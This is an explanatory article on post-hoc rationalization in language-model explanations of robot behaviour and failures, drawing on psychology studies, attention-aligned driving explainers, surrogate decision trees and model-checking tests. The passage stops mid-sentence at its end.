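# Post-hoc rationalization in language explanations of robot behavior and failures

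## What separates a report from a reconstruction

Post-hoc rationalization means explaining a behavior after the event with a plausible reason that the explainer has not traced to the actual cause. Psychologists have documented it in people for about half a century. It matters in robotics because a language model attached to a robot will answer "why did you do that?" in fluent sentences. An operator might ask this after a delivery robot blocks a corridor, or an investigator might ask it after a robot arm hurts someone. Some answers draw on a record of what caused the robot's behavior. Others are guesses based on a video or on general knowledge of how robots tend to behave, and readers can't tell from the wording alone which kind they have.

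How much of a record exists depends on the robot's *policy*, the program or neural network that turns its observations into actions. In a modular robot, separate programs divide the work. A perception program turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, a planner picks a route or a sequence of steps, and a motion program converts the plan into motor commands. The programs exchange messages in a format that people designed, so an engineer can save messages such as "Obstacle, 0.8 metres ahead" and read them later.

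A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, has few such seams. It is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts, and that developers then train further on demonstrations of robot tasks. It takes camera images and an instruction ("bring the parcel to room 12") and outputs robot actions. In between lie large arrays of numbers, and none of them carries a label such as "obstacle". Some VLAs also output a *chain of thought*, text that comes before the action and reads like the reasoning behind it. How far the action depends on that text remains poorly understood, according to Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*

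### A robot stops at a doorway

In an invented example, a delivery robot in an office corridor stops at an open doorway because its perception program has mistaken the reflection of a ceiling lamp in the polished floor for a solid object in its path. At the same moment, a person walks by, well to one side. The building manager gives a language model only the video from a corridor camera and asks why the robot stopped. The model answers, "The robot stopped to let a person pass."

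The sentence is wrong, although it fits everything in the video and matches what people expect of a robot in a corridor. The manager has to change something to find that out. When the robot repeats the run with nobody in the corridor, it stops again. When the manager lays a mat over the shiny patch and the person walks past as before, the robot drives through. Each test is an *intervention*, which means changing one factor while holding the rest fixed to see whether the behavior changes. Foutter and colleagues reason the same way about a car that changes lanes around a fallen tree. If the tree is the reason, the car should drive straight on once the tree is gone.

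The example yields two questions to put to any explanation of a robot's behavior:

- Does the stated factor change the behavior when someone alters it?
- Would the account have differed had the cause differed?

We can use the mat and the empty corridor to answer the question about the stated factor. To test whether the explanation depends on the actual cause, suppose the robot had stopped because of a low battery, a wheel fault, or a new delivery order while the same person walked past. The video would look the same in each case, so the language model would have no basis for a different explanation. Now suppose the manager connects the model to the robot's message log. The model can then answer that the robot stopped for an obstacle if its input includes "obstacle, 0.8 metres", and its answer changes if the input includes "battery low" instead.

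A logged account like this is a *report* because it draws on a record of what produced the behavior, so a different cause would have led to a different account. A *reconstruction* is an account that a person or program infers afterwards from what an observer could see, and it may be true or false. It becomes a *post-hoc rationalization* when it presents a plausible reason as the cause without access to that cause, as the manager's answer did. If the manager had said that the robot may have stopped for the person, but that the video does not show what the sensors registered, the answer would have been an honest reconstruction.

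Researchers who study whether language models can describe their own internal states set nearly the same requirement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a self-description to be accurate and also to depend causally on the internal state, so that if the state were different, the description would change too. An accurate self-description can still fail the causal condition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise calls for a causal chain from the state to the description.

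Neither question is foolproof in practice. If the person had walked straight into the robot's path while the reflection was also there, either one alone would have stopped the robot, and removing only one would have changed nothing. The manager would have to remove each one separately and then both together. Logs have a different weakness because they trace the cause back only so far. The saved message records only "obstacle", and a person still has to infer or test whether the obstacle was a lamp's reflection. A useful account of the stop will therefore probably be part report and part reconstruction, and it helps if the reader can tell which part is which.

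### Faithful, plausible and true

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the behavior, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping these properties separate in the study of language-processing systems, and noted that an explanation can have either one without the other. In one of their examples, which is similar to the doorway case, developers add a separate component to a decision-making model to write explanations, and train that component on explanations written by people. This training favors sentences like those a person would write, but it doesn't guarantee that they match how the model reached its decision.

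A faithful explanation of why a robot acted can still mislead someone about the world. Suppose the perception program had labeled the reflection "person", and that message had made the planner halt. The explanation "the robot stopped because it detected a person" would be faithful, but a manager who took it to mean that somebody was standing in the doorway would be mistaken. An explanation inferred only from the video can also be correct. If a person had stepped in front of the robot and it had stopped for that reason, the language model with only the video would have produced the same sentence as before, and it would have been true. Such inferences are often right, so a manager who checked a few ordinary stops might reasonably form a high opinion of the system. That opinion would be wrong for stops with unusual causes, which are the ones people are likely to ask about.

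Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers can't spot an unfaithful explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. They also reject testing whether people do their jobs better with the explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them. A robot's explanations could likewise be useful without being faithful if they were just clumsier on bad runs.

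That leaves intervention, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) takes the same view of models that handle images. The measurement is still indirect. Nobody can watch a neural network's decision process and compare it with a sentence, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would drop the yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They would instead ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. For the delivery robot, the answer might be that its explanations are dependable for obstacle stops but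 not for route choices.

### Why the cup fell, and why the policy gripped it there

"Why did the robot drop the cup?" can be a question about physics or about the policy, and the two require very different evidence.

Suppose the gripper closes on the wet rim of a cup, and the cup turns between the fingers and falls. An observer with a decent video can often work out why it fell without access to the policy, because the video shows the relevant events and cups slip in much the same way whoever is holding them. But a slip from a wet surface and a slip from too weak a grip can look alike, and telling them apart takes a force reading.

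It is much harder to determine why the policy gripped the rim when the cup had a handle. The reason here is whatever in the image, the instruction and the policy's training produced this grasp instead of another. Perhaps a shadow hid the handle from the camera, or perhaps most cups in the training demonstrations had no handles. The video is compatible with either explanation. In a modular robot, the planner's log may list the grasps it evaluated and their scores, but a VLA need not produce any such list. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) contrasted "introspective" explanations with rationalizations in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, and acknowledged that no human annotator could supply a driving network's true reasons.

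A single sentence can easily mix a report of what a robot did with a reconstruction of why. In "The robot dropped the cup because it did not notice that the rim was wet," a video can confirm the drop but not the claim about perception. The accurate report makes the explanation seem more credible. To test the explanation, an engineer would have to dry the rim, or turn the handle toward the camera, and see whether the policy produces a different grasp.

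### People explaining their own choices

Much of the vocabulary here comes from psychology, where the evidence is older and in some areas better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments, added several small ones, and proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair of nylon stockings from four laid in a row and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. One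 pair, "ocean–moon", was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. Instead, they talked about how well known the brand was or what their mothers used.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, comes closest to testing whether people's accounts of their behavior would change if its cause changed. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third acknowledged the hint, even under persistent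 questioning. Some participants had first seen a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown didn't help. All of them credited the decoy and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons consult a theory about what usually causes what. Under such a theory, a stocking's knit is a believable reason for liking it, but its position on a table is not. If they are right, outsiders with the same theory should give the same answers, and the theory should sometimes be right. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions by having participants read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. These readers judged the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced them. Other participants,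 who never saw a file, estimated how such details would influence a person. For judgments of intelligence, the measured effects correlated 0.94 with the readers' accounts and 0.98 with the outsiders' estimates. For how much readers liked the applicant, their accounts correlated −0.31 with the measured effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

So the readers explained their intelligence judgments very accurately, but on this evidence their explanations were still reconstructions. "Telling More Than We Can Know" proposes a standard that also suits machines, which is that an explanation is evidence of inside knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guesses of outsiders given a general description of the situation. The paper also acknowledges limits. Its studies deliberately used situations in which people were expected to be wrong, shoppers may have denied the position effect for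 fear of looking silly, and the results could not show that people are never accurate.

Group comparisons like these cannot show that any particular person's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that could. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants caught the swap at the time in 46 of 354 such rounds (13%), and in no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. Raters who did not know which rounds involved a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons given for real choices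 and for swapped ones. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other face. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

Newer results are less bleak. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer, showing photographs to 41 people with eight swaps each. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps on the spot. Afterwards they correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils had widened at swaps they said nothing about. Many had blamed a wrong key press or assumed that the swap was part of the experiment. This version used no card trick and gave participants plenty of time to look, so it does not prove that the 2005 participants had noticed too, but it does make "blindness" a doubtful name. Arguably the more relevant part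 of the original finding survives, since eight of the ten people who never objected said that they had given reasons for the substituted picture anyway.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) poses a deeper challenge. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. Stated and estimated weights correlated between 0.57 and 0.86 on average, depending on the study. Outsiders who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy were clearly worse at estimating the weights; the choosers' own statements explained two to five times as much of the variation. By outperforming observers, the choosers passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had set. *Telling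 Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection, that the stocking study concerned the causes of a decision, which introspection is not supposed to reveal. This may matter a good deal for an account of human self-knowledge, but an investigator with a damaged robot is looking for the cause.

People sometimes report the reasons for their choices and sometimes reconstruct them. They seem to report more accurately on factors they deliberately weighed than on influences nobody would think of as a reason, such as an item's position on a table.

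### How far the comparison with machines goes

The human studies fairly directly support the conclusion that a robot can give a confident, detailed, sensible explanation without access to the cause, so confidence and detail are not evidence of access. Engineers can also reuse the studies' experimental designs. They can plant a cause, as the card trick did, and check whether the explanation reflects it, or they can test whether a robot's account of itself is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

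The studies do not show that language models go wrong by the same mechanism as people. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) presents the resemblance only as a structural analogy. It notes that patients who confabulate after brain damage are not lying, because they believe what they say. An investigator can find out that the robot stopped because of a reflection without deciding whether a language model believes anything.

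Unlike the shoppers, who were explaining their own choices, the language model at the doorway explains the output of another program. Like the outsiders in the job-applicant study, it works from a description of the scene and a theory of what usually happens. Better access to its own workings would not help, because the other program made the decision. The comparison with people is closer when a single network both acts and explains, but the evidence is mixed on whether models can report on their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another experiment, models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Both experiments concern text, so they are only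 indirect evidence about explanations of a robot's movements.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested choice blindness in people and language models. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written replies, and when the reply they had rejected was swapped in for the one they had chosen, they missed the swap 91% of the time. Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected, and nine of them accepted the error in at most 1.5% of trials. But the models' earlier answers and reasons were still in the conversation, so comparing them with people could make their self-knowledge look better than it was. When Wu reduced the earlier answer to a bare label, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every error, apparently by rereading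 the two replies. In either case, the models were working from text in the conversation, which can establish what a model chose but leaves open what caused the choice.

Robots are easier to test than shoppers because engineers can save a robot's camera images, internal messages and motor commands, then rerun the same policy on the same images with one detail changed. A psychologist can't send a shopper back to the table with the stockings in a different order and no memory of the first visit. But testing a robot this way requires its records and the ability to rerun its policy, and a language model that receives only the robot's visible behavior has neither.

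## Explaining a controller from its observed behavior

Researchers were building separate explainers for robots and game-playing programs before large language models became common. In all of these systems, a policy, often called a controller, picks the actions, and a second program writes sentences about them. Depending on the design, the second program receives only the situation and the action, or also part of the controller's internal state, or a simplified copy of the controller's behavior. The published scores for these systems look good, but how to interpret them depends on what the explanations were compared with.

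### Saying what a human player would say

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) defined "AI rationalization" as explaining an agent's behavior as if a human had performed it, where an *agent* is any program that chooses actions. They wrote that the explanations need not reflect how the agent really decides, though they should still give some insight into what it is doing. People come up with plausible reasons when pressed, they argued, and listeners accept these reasons and learn something from them. A robot that talked this way would be easy for non-experts to understand and fast enough to answer in real time. Anyone who needed a more accurate account might have to add another technique.

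The researchers tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river with floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud and then matched their transcribed remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences and determines which kind suits which situation. They then used the grammar to produce a sentence for every possible combination of starting state, move and resulting state, and set aside a fifth of these examples for testing.

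An *encoder-decoder* network, a design borrowed from machine translation, then learned to turn situations into sentences. Its input is a string of symbols representing the game map before the move, the move itself, and the map afterwards. The encoder compresses this string into a list of numbers. The decoder turns the list into a sentence one word at a time, and an attention mechanism gives some parts of the input more weight than others at each word. One resulting sentence describes being stuck among obstacles and having to wait patiently for a gap.

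To score the network, the researchers checked whether each new sentence most resembled the output of the grammar rule that had produced the test sentence. The two matched in 78%, 69% and 80% of cases on three maps with different numbers of obstacles. Always choosing the most common kind of sentence would have scored between 17% and 20%.

The network learned fairly well which remark fits which situation, but its sentences are reconstructions, because it never receives the agent's reasons. Suppose an agent has learned by trial and error to assign a value to each move, and it hops forward because "forward" has a value of 0.62 and "wait" has 0.60. The network receives neither number, and it would produce the same sentence if an agent moving at random happened to make the same hop in the same place. The grammar could have generated the whole training set before any agent had played a game.

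Ehsan and colleagues told their readers that the explanations were rationalizations, but viewers did not see that label and knew the system only as "Robot A". Viewers found the explanations more satisfying than bare announcements of each move.

### Making the explainer look where the driving network looks

Kim and colleagues wanted explanations with a real connection to the controller. Their driving network takes dashcam images, the car's recent motion and navigation data, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It divides each image into a grid of regions and assigns each region an *attention weight*, and the weights sum to 1. The network multiplies each region's information by that region's weight before using it, so a region with a weight near zero can hardly affect the driving.

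A second network uses the driving network's output and information from the images to generate sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red." The researchers trained the driving network first and then froze it, so training the second network could not change how the car drove.

They built the explainer in several versions. In the *strongly aligned* version, the explainer works directly from the image regions as the driving network has weighted them. In the *weakly aligned* version it has an attention map of its own, but training penalizes it for departing from the driving network's map. An unaligned version has its own map and no penalty, and Kim and colleagues call its output rationalization. The penalty is

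L = λ · Σₜ Σᵢ cₜᵢ · (log cₜᵢ − log eₜᵢ)

Here cₜᵢ is the weight that the controller gives to region i at time t, eₜᵢ is the explainer's weight for the same region, and λ sets how much the penalty counts in training. The double sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when the two maps are identical. For example, in an image with only two regions, the controller might give 0.9 to the car ahead and 0.1 to a road sign. The sum is then about 0.37 (with natural logarithms) if the explainer splits its weight evenly, and about 1.76 if it gives 0.1 to the car and 0.9 to the sign.

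In one published example, the controller attended to a vehicle in front, and the aligned explainers generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The unaligned explainer's attention map missed the vehicle, and its explanation was that the car was turning right. Alignment therefore preserves part of the link between the explanation and the policy, because an aligned explainer would have used a different part of the image if the controller had attended to something else.

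An attention map shows where the controller's information came from, but not what it used there. For example, the region around the car ahead also contains brake lights, a shadow and a stretch of road. A heavily weighted region may also have no effect on the driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed to an earlier filter that keeps only the regions that affect the network's output. That filter had removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels, but they left adding it to future work.

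Later research gives more reason for caution about attention. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* lists attention among the methods that often yield plausible explanations that do not represent the model's behavior. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, using r², the share of variation in one measurement that another accounts for. The attention patterns of different open models were very similar (median r² 0.90), but one model's attention accounted for almost none of the change in another's answers when the researchers deleted sentences from the input (median r² 0.005). Those models process text and differ in design from the 2018 driving network, so the result is suggestive at best for cars.

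### What agreement with observers measures

Kim and colleagues created a dataset called *BDD-X* to train and grade the explainer. It covers more than 77 hours of driving in 6,984 dashcam videos. People recruited online watched the videos, imagined being driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. Because the cars had human drivers, these explanations are onlookers' guesses about other people's reasons, and the researchers used them to grade explanations of a neural network. The researchers call the annotations post-hoc rationalizations and add that they reflect typical causes of human driving.

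The main metric was CIDEr-D, which scores an explanation by the word sequences it shares with the reference and gives distinctive phrases more weight than common ones. Three human judges also rated explanations for 250 video segments, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two judges approved it.

| Version of the explainer | CIDEr-D, ordinary controller attention | CIDEr-D, sparser controller attention | Judges rated correct |
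|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 61.99 | not reported | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The main comparison is between scores of 61.99 and 69.52, but the two versions differ in both alignment and attention. For the higher-scoring version, the researchers also trained the driving network to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, which raised its average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². With ordinary attention, alignment added only 0.25 or 2.20 points. Without a result for an unaligned explainer with sparser attention, we can't tell how much of the 7.53-point gain came from alignment.

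The human ratings differ even less. On 250 stretches of video, ratings of 66.0% and 64.0% correspond to 165 and 160 approvals, a gap that could easily be chance. The strongly aligned explainer, which is tied most closely to the controller, came last with 156. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may give weight to places where a stop sign *could* be, which confuses an explainer forced to use the same regions. If they are right, the judges rated that explainer lower because of its connection to the controller.

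A bigger problem is that neither measure can distinguish a faithful explanation from a conventional one. The driving network might slow at a junction because of a footbridge's shadow, since such shadows often fell just before traffic lights in its training videos. If the light happens to be red, the annotator writes "because the light is red." An explainer that produces the same words would get a high score and the judges' approval, while one that correctly names the shadow would score close to zero and the judges would mark it wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human reference answers in general because these reflect what people think a model *should* do, whereas a good method must also explain the model's mistakes.

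Agreement between annotators doesn't show that their reasons are correct. When two annotators marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97.49 against each other on CIDEr, a close relative of CIDEr-D, compared with 28.39 for randomly chosen reasons. Where both had described the action in identical words, the score was 200.72, but a reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 136.72. Much of the agreement seems to come from common knowledge about why cars stop, turn or speed up, which a person can have without watching the clip. The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study relied on the same kind of knowledge.

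The comparisons with annotators and judges include no intervention, such as painting out the red light while keeping the shadow to see whether the driving network still slows the car. Kim and colleagues appropriately conclude only that tying the explainer to the controller makes explanations more plausible to people.

### Fitting a decision tree to the behavior

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) build a readable imitation of the policy, called a *surrogate*, without examining the policy's internals. Their surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action.

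They fit the tree with DAgger, an established method. The tree first learns from examples of the policy's behavior. Then it takes control and, being imperfect, gets into situations that the policy would have avoided. The method records what the policy would do in those situations, adds this to the data, and fits the tree again. The paper describes the approach as using only observed states and actions, but DAgger in its usual form also requires someone to be able to run the policy on new situations, which a recording of its behavior doesn't allow.

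When a user wants an explanation, a program traces the path through the decision tree that leads from the current situation to the chosen action. It writes this path as text and puts it in a prompt for a language model, together with the action, a description of the environment and a few examples. The language model turns the path into ordinary prose.

The most informative test was a simulated rescue mission in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the policies by hand, so unlike the BDD-X annotators, they knew each agent's true strategy. A "Search" agent explores every room before dealing with rubble or victims, a "Rescue" agent deals with them as soon as it finds them, and a "Fixed" agent ignores both and moves in a set pattern.

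Suppose the engineer moves one room to the east, and both Search and Rescue would have made that move. A viewer can't tell from a video of the move which strategy the engineer is following, but the path through the tree can help, because it contains questions about unexplored rooms for a Search agent and about rubble for a Rescue agent. In such ambiguous situations, GPT-4 with the path named the right strategy 90% of the time for both kinds of agent. When the researchers instead gave it samples of the agent's past situations and actions, it was right 60% of the time for Rescue and never for Search. With only the current situation and action, it was right 70% of the time for Rescue and never for Search. GPT-4 evidently assumed by default that an engineer on a rescue mission was there to rescue. The path also improved accuracy for the Fixed agent, where GPT-4 was right 80% of the time with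 the path, compared with 5% and zero with the other two inputs.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, though each figure rests on only 20 hand-checked explanations. The same move in the same room produced different explanations when different programs were behind it, as it must if the explanations report how the program chose the move. The evidence is much weaker for the details than for the broad strategy. In ambiguous situations under Search, the explanations identified the specific room the agent was heading for only 35% of the time, and only 25% when the agent's goal was more than one step away. The hand-written policies were also easy to capture, since a decision tree can express a rule like "explore first, then clear rubble". A neural network's policy may not reduce to such a simple rule.

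In a further study, 29 participants watched an agent move, predicted its next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. They did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, and also better than with explanations based on samples of past behavior or with the tree's path in its raw form. The paper gives odds ratios of 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1 for these comparisons, but its main text and appendix match them to different comparisons, so the size of each advantage is unclear. Explanations by a human expert did not differ significantly from the tree-based ones, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

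Better prediction helps someone who works next to a robot. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) builds a similar goal into training. It withholds the agent's decision from the explaining language model, so the model has to infer the decision from the context instead of restating it. But a correct prediction can rest on a wrong reason. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of the Fixed agent's past behavior, it predicted the agent's next move correctly 65% of the time and the agent's reason for moving 0% of the time. GPT-4 had picked up that the agent went back and forth between north and south, but it supplied purposes the agent didn't have.

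The paper accepts that no explanation made after the fact is guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision process, and argues that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough for its purpose. People get along well with pets, for example, with only rough theories about what the animals want. This defense is fair if the purpose is to guess where the robot will go next, but an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat of an accident needs to know what caused it.

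Users like to ask "what if" questions, and the answers call for similar care. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, Zhang, Guo and colleagues let people ask how the agent would have behaved if some feature of the situation had been different. The language model answers without any intervention on the situation. It infers the answer from the prompt, which contains only the branch of the tree that the agent's actual situation led to.

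### When a good imitation has the wrong cause

The usual measure of a surrogate is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the original. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can fail badly even when fidelity is high.

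*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Engineers train a network to imitate a human driver from images that show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly predicts whether the driver is braking, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. It then matches the driver on new recordings but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on cues in the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls the same error "latching", because the imitator latches on to traces of earlier actions.

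De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to what the imitator could see. In Pong, they showed that action as a small number on the screen. The imitator that saw the number matched held-out recordings of the expert more closely than the one that did not, but played worse. They found the same pattern in another group's driving experiment, where giving a network the car's past positions improved its match with recorded driving, but the network drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

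A decision tree fitted to a robot's behavior is also an imitator, but it copies the robot's policy instead of a human driver. If the tree uses the dashboard brake light to predict braking, a language model that reads its path will write, "The car braked because the brake light was on." That sentence reverses cause and effect, even though the tree may agree with the policy in nearly every recorded case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on misleading correlations. Here the explanation would also attribute such a reliance to a policy that had none.

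DAgger offers some protection. When a tree that brakes only when the light is on takes control, it fails to brake for a pedestrian while the light is off, and DAgger records that the policy would have braked. That example contradicts the tree's rule. But this only works for situations the tree reaches. If two features always occur together in those situations, the data can't show which of them the policy uses.

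A surrogate also can't identify a cause that is missing from its inputs. Suppose an engineer fits a tree to the delivery robot from the doorway example, and gives it the distance to the nearest person, the battery level and the state of the door, but not the lamp's reflection. If most people in the building pass that doorway in the evening, when the lamp is on, the tree may well use "person within three metres" as the best available predictor of a stop. Its fidelity could be excellent even though its explanation repeats the building manager's original mistake.

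Chlenski and colleagues compared how much eleven language models agree on decisions with how much they agree on the causes of those decisions. They measured each model's leaning toward yes or no, then deleted sentences from the passages one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed that leaning. The median r² between two models was 0.72 for the leanings and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. The first figure is partly due to capable models tending to get the same questions right, and among questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more on the effects of the deletions than on the leanings. The size of the gap therefore depends on how one measures it, but two models can still agree closely on the answers and much less on which sentences matter.

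De Haan and colleagues' remedy would also suit surrogate explanations. They trained one network that can run with any subset of its input features switched off, so it acts as a large family of imitators that rely on different features. Then they looked for situations in which the imitators disagreed most and asked the expert what to do there. An engineer could similarly fit several trees to a robot's behavior using different features, find situations where the trees' predictions differ, and run the policy on those. If the policy brakes for a pedestrian whether the light is on or off, the engineer can reject the tree that depends on the light. A surrogate that passes many such tests is much better evidence about the cause of the behavior than one that merely has high fidelity on recorded behavior.

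Zhang and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to VLAs because its trees need structured inputs, such as the location of each piece of rubble, and can't work from camera images. Somebody would first have to convert the images into a list of named features, and that list may omit the cause of an odd movement.

### Grading explainers against exact answers

Language models' prior expectations affect their explanations, as when GPT-4 assumed that every engineer was a rescuer. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested how much these expectations matter in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain why trained agents had failed in two standard test environments. One was Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft simulation that appears in many tutorials. In some prompts they removed its name and reversed the order of the numbers that describe the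 spacecraft's state. With these changes, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower on correctness but the same or higher on helpfulness and conciseness, while DeepSeek-R1's improved on every measure. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 did the grading, though one of the researchers also reviewed the grades. The drop in correctness is what one would expect if GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had partly been recalling how Lunar Lander usually goes wrong.

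Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, ask language models questions whose answers a program has already computed, so no human or AI has to judge the responses. Their seven small environments include a slippery grid, a water-level control task and the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Every action's possible results have known probabilities, so the program, called a *model checker*, can examine every reachable situation and calculate exactly how likely the agent is to reach its goal.

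In one type of question, the model has to rank the moves up, down, left and right from best to worst. The prompt describes a five-by-five grid with an exit in one corner and a trap, and gives the agent's position. Suppose the agent is directly above the trap. For each move, the checker calculates the chance of reaching the exit if the agent makes that move and plays perfectly afterwards. If these chances are 0.95 for right, 0.90 for up and for left, and 0 for down, the correct ranking has right first and down last, with the other two in either order. Other questions are about the chance of success, which of two situations is safer, or whether a group of situations includes a dead end, from which the agent can't reach the goal.

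These tests used situations selected to be difficult. Averaged over the seven environments, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, passed 43%. Random answers passed 51%. On randomly chosen situations, Gemma 3 1B scored 55%, about the same as random answers at 54%. Qwen3.5's scores varied widely by environment, with 99% on the river-crossing puzzle and 59% on a job-scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%. The puzzle's solution is well known, so memorization may have helped, although Gross and Spieker did not test for that. Questions about the worst action were among the hardest, with an average of 60% across all the models and random answers, which is a concern for anyone who wants explanations of dangerous behavior.

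An explainer that has to reason from the situation must pass such tests. "The agent went right to avoid the trap" is correct only if going down leads into the trap and going right still leads to the exit. A model that ranks "down" first has these facts wrong and could produce a sound explanation only by luck.

But passing isn't enough, because the questions aren't about the policy the model is supposed to explain. Two agents above the trap might both go right, one because it has learned to avoid traps and the other because it always goes right, much like Zhang and colleagues' Fixed agent. A language model with a perfect score could say that either one was avoiding the trap, and it would be wrong about the second. Its knowledge of the grid would make the wrong explanation more convincing, because the model could find a good reason for any sensible move. A bad move poses a different problem.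 If an agent steps down into the trap because its camera missed it, the checker's ranking shows that the move was a mistake but not that the camera caused it.

Gross and Spieker state that they test knowledge of optimal behavior. They note that a model checker can also analyze a particular policy by fixing the action it takes in each situation and calculating what follows. This would show exactly where the policy's choices lead, but not which part of its input produced those choices. Larger language models would probably pass more of the tests, but they would have no more information about the policy than the small ones. An explainer that reads the robot's logs has some of that information.

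## Explaining failures from video, logs and causal models

Systems that explain robot failures receive anything from a pair of camera images to a full log of the robot's decisions. With more of this record, a system can base its explanations more on what happened inside the robot, but a language model given a complete log can still invent a cause. Failures are useful for testing explanations because researchers can cause them deliberately, which engineers call *fault injection*. For example, researchers can stop the gripper from closing and check whether the explanation names that failure.

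### Writing a history of the run from sensor data

Earlier systems for explaining robot failures each covered a narrow set of problems, such as failed attempts to pick something up. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, wanted a general one. Their program turns what the robot sensed into a written history and gives it to GPT-4 in four steps:

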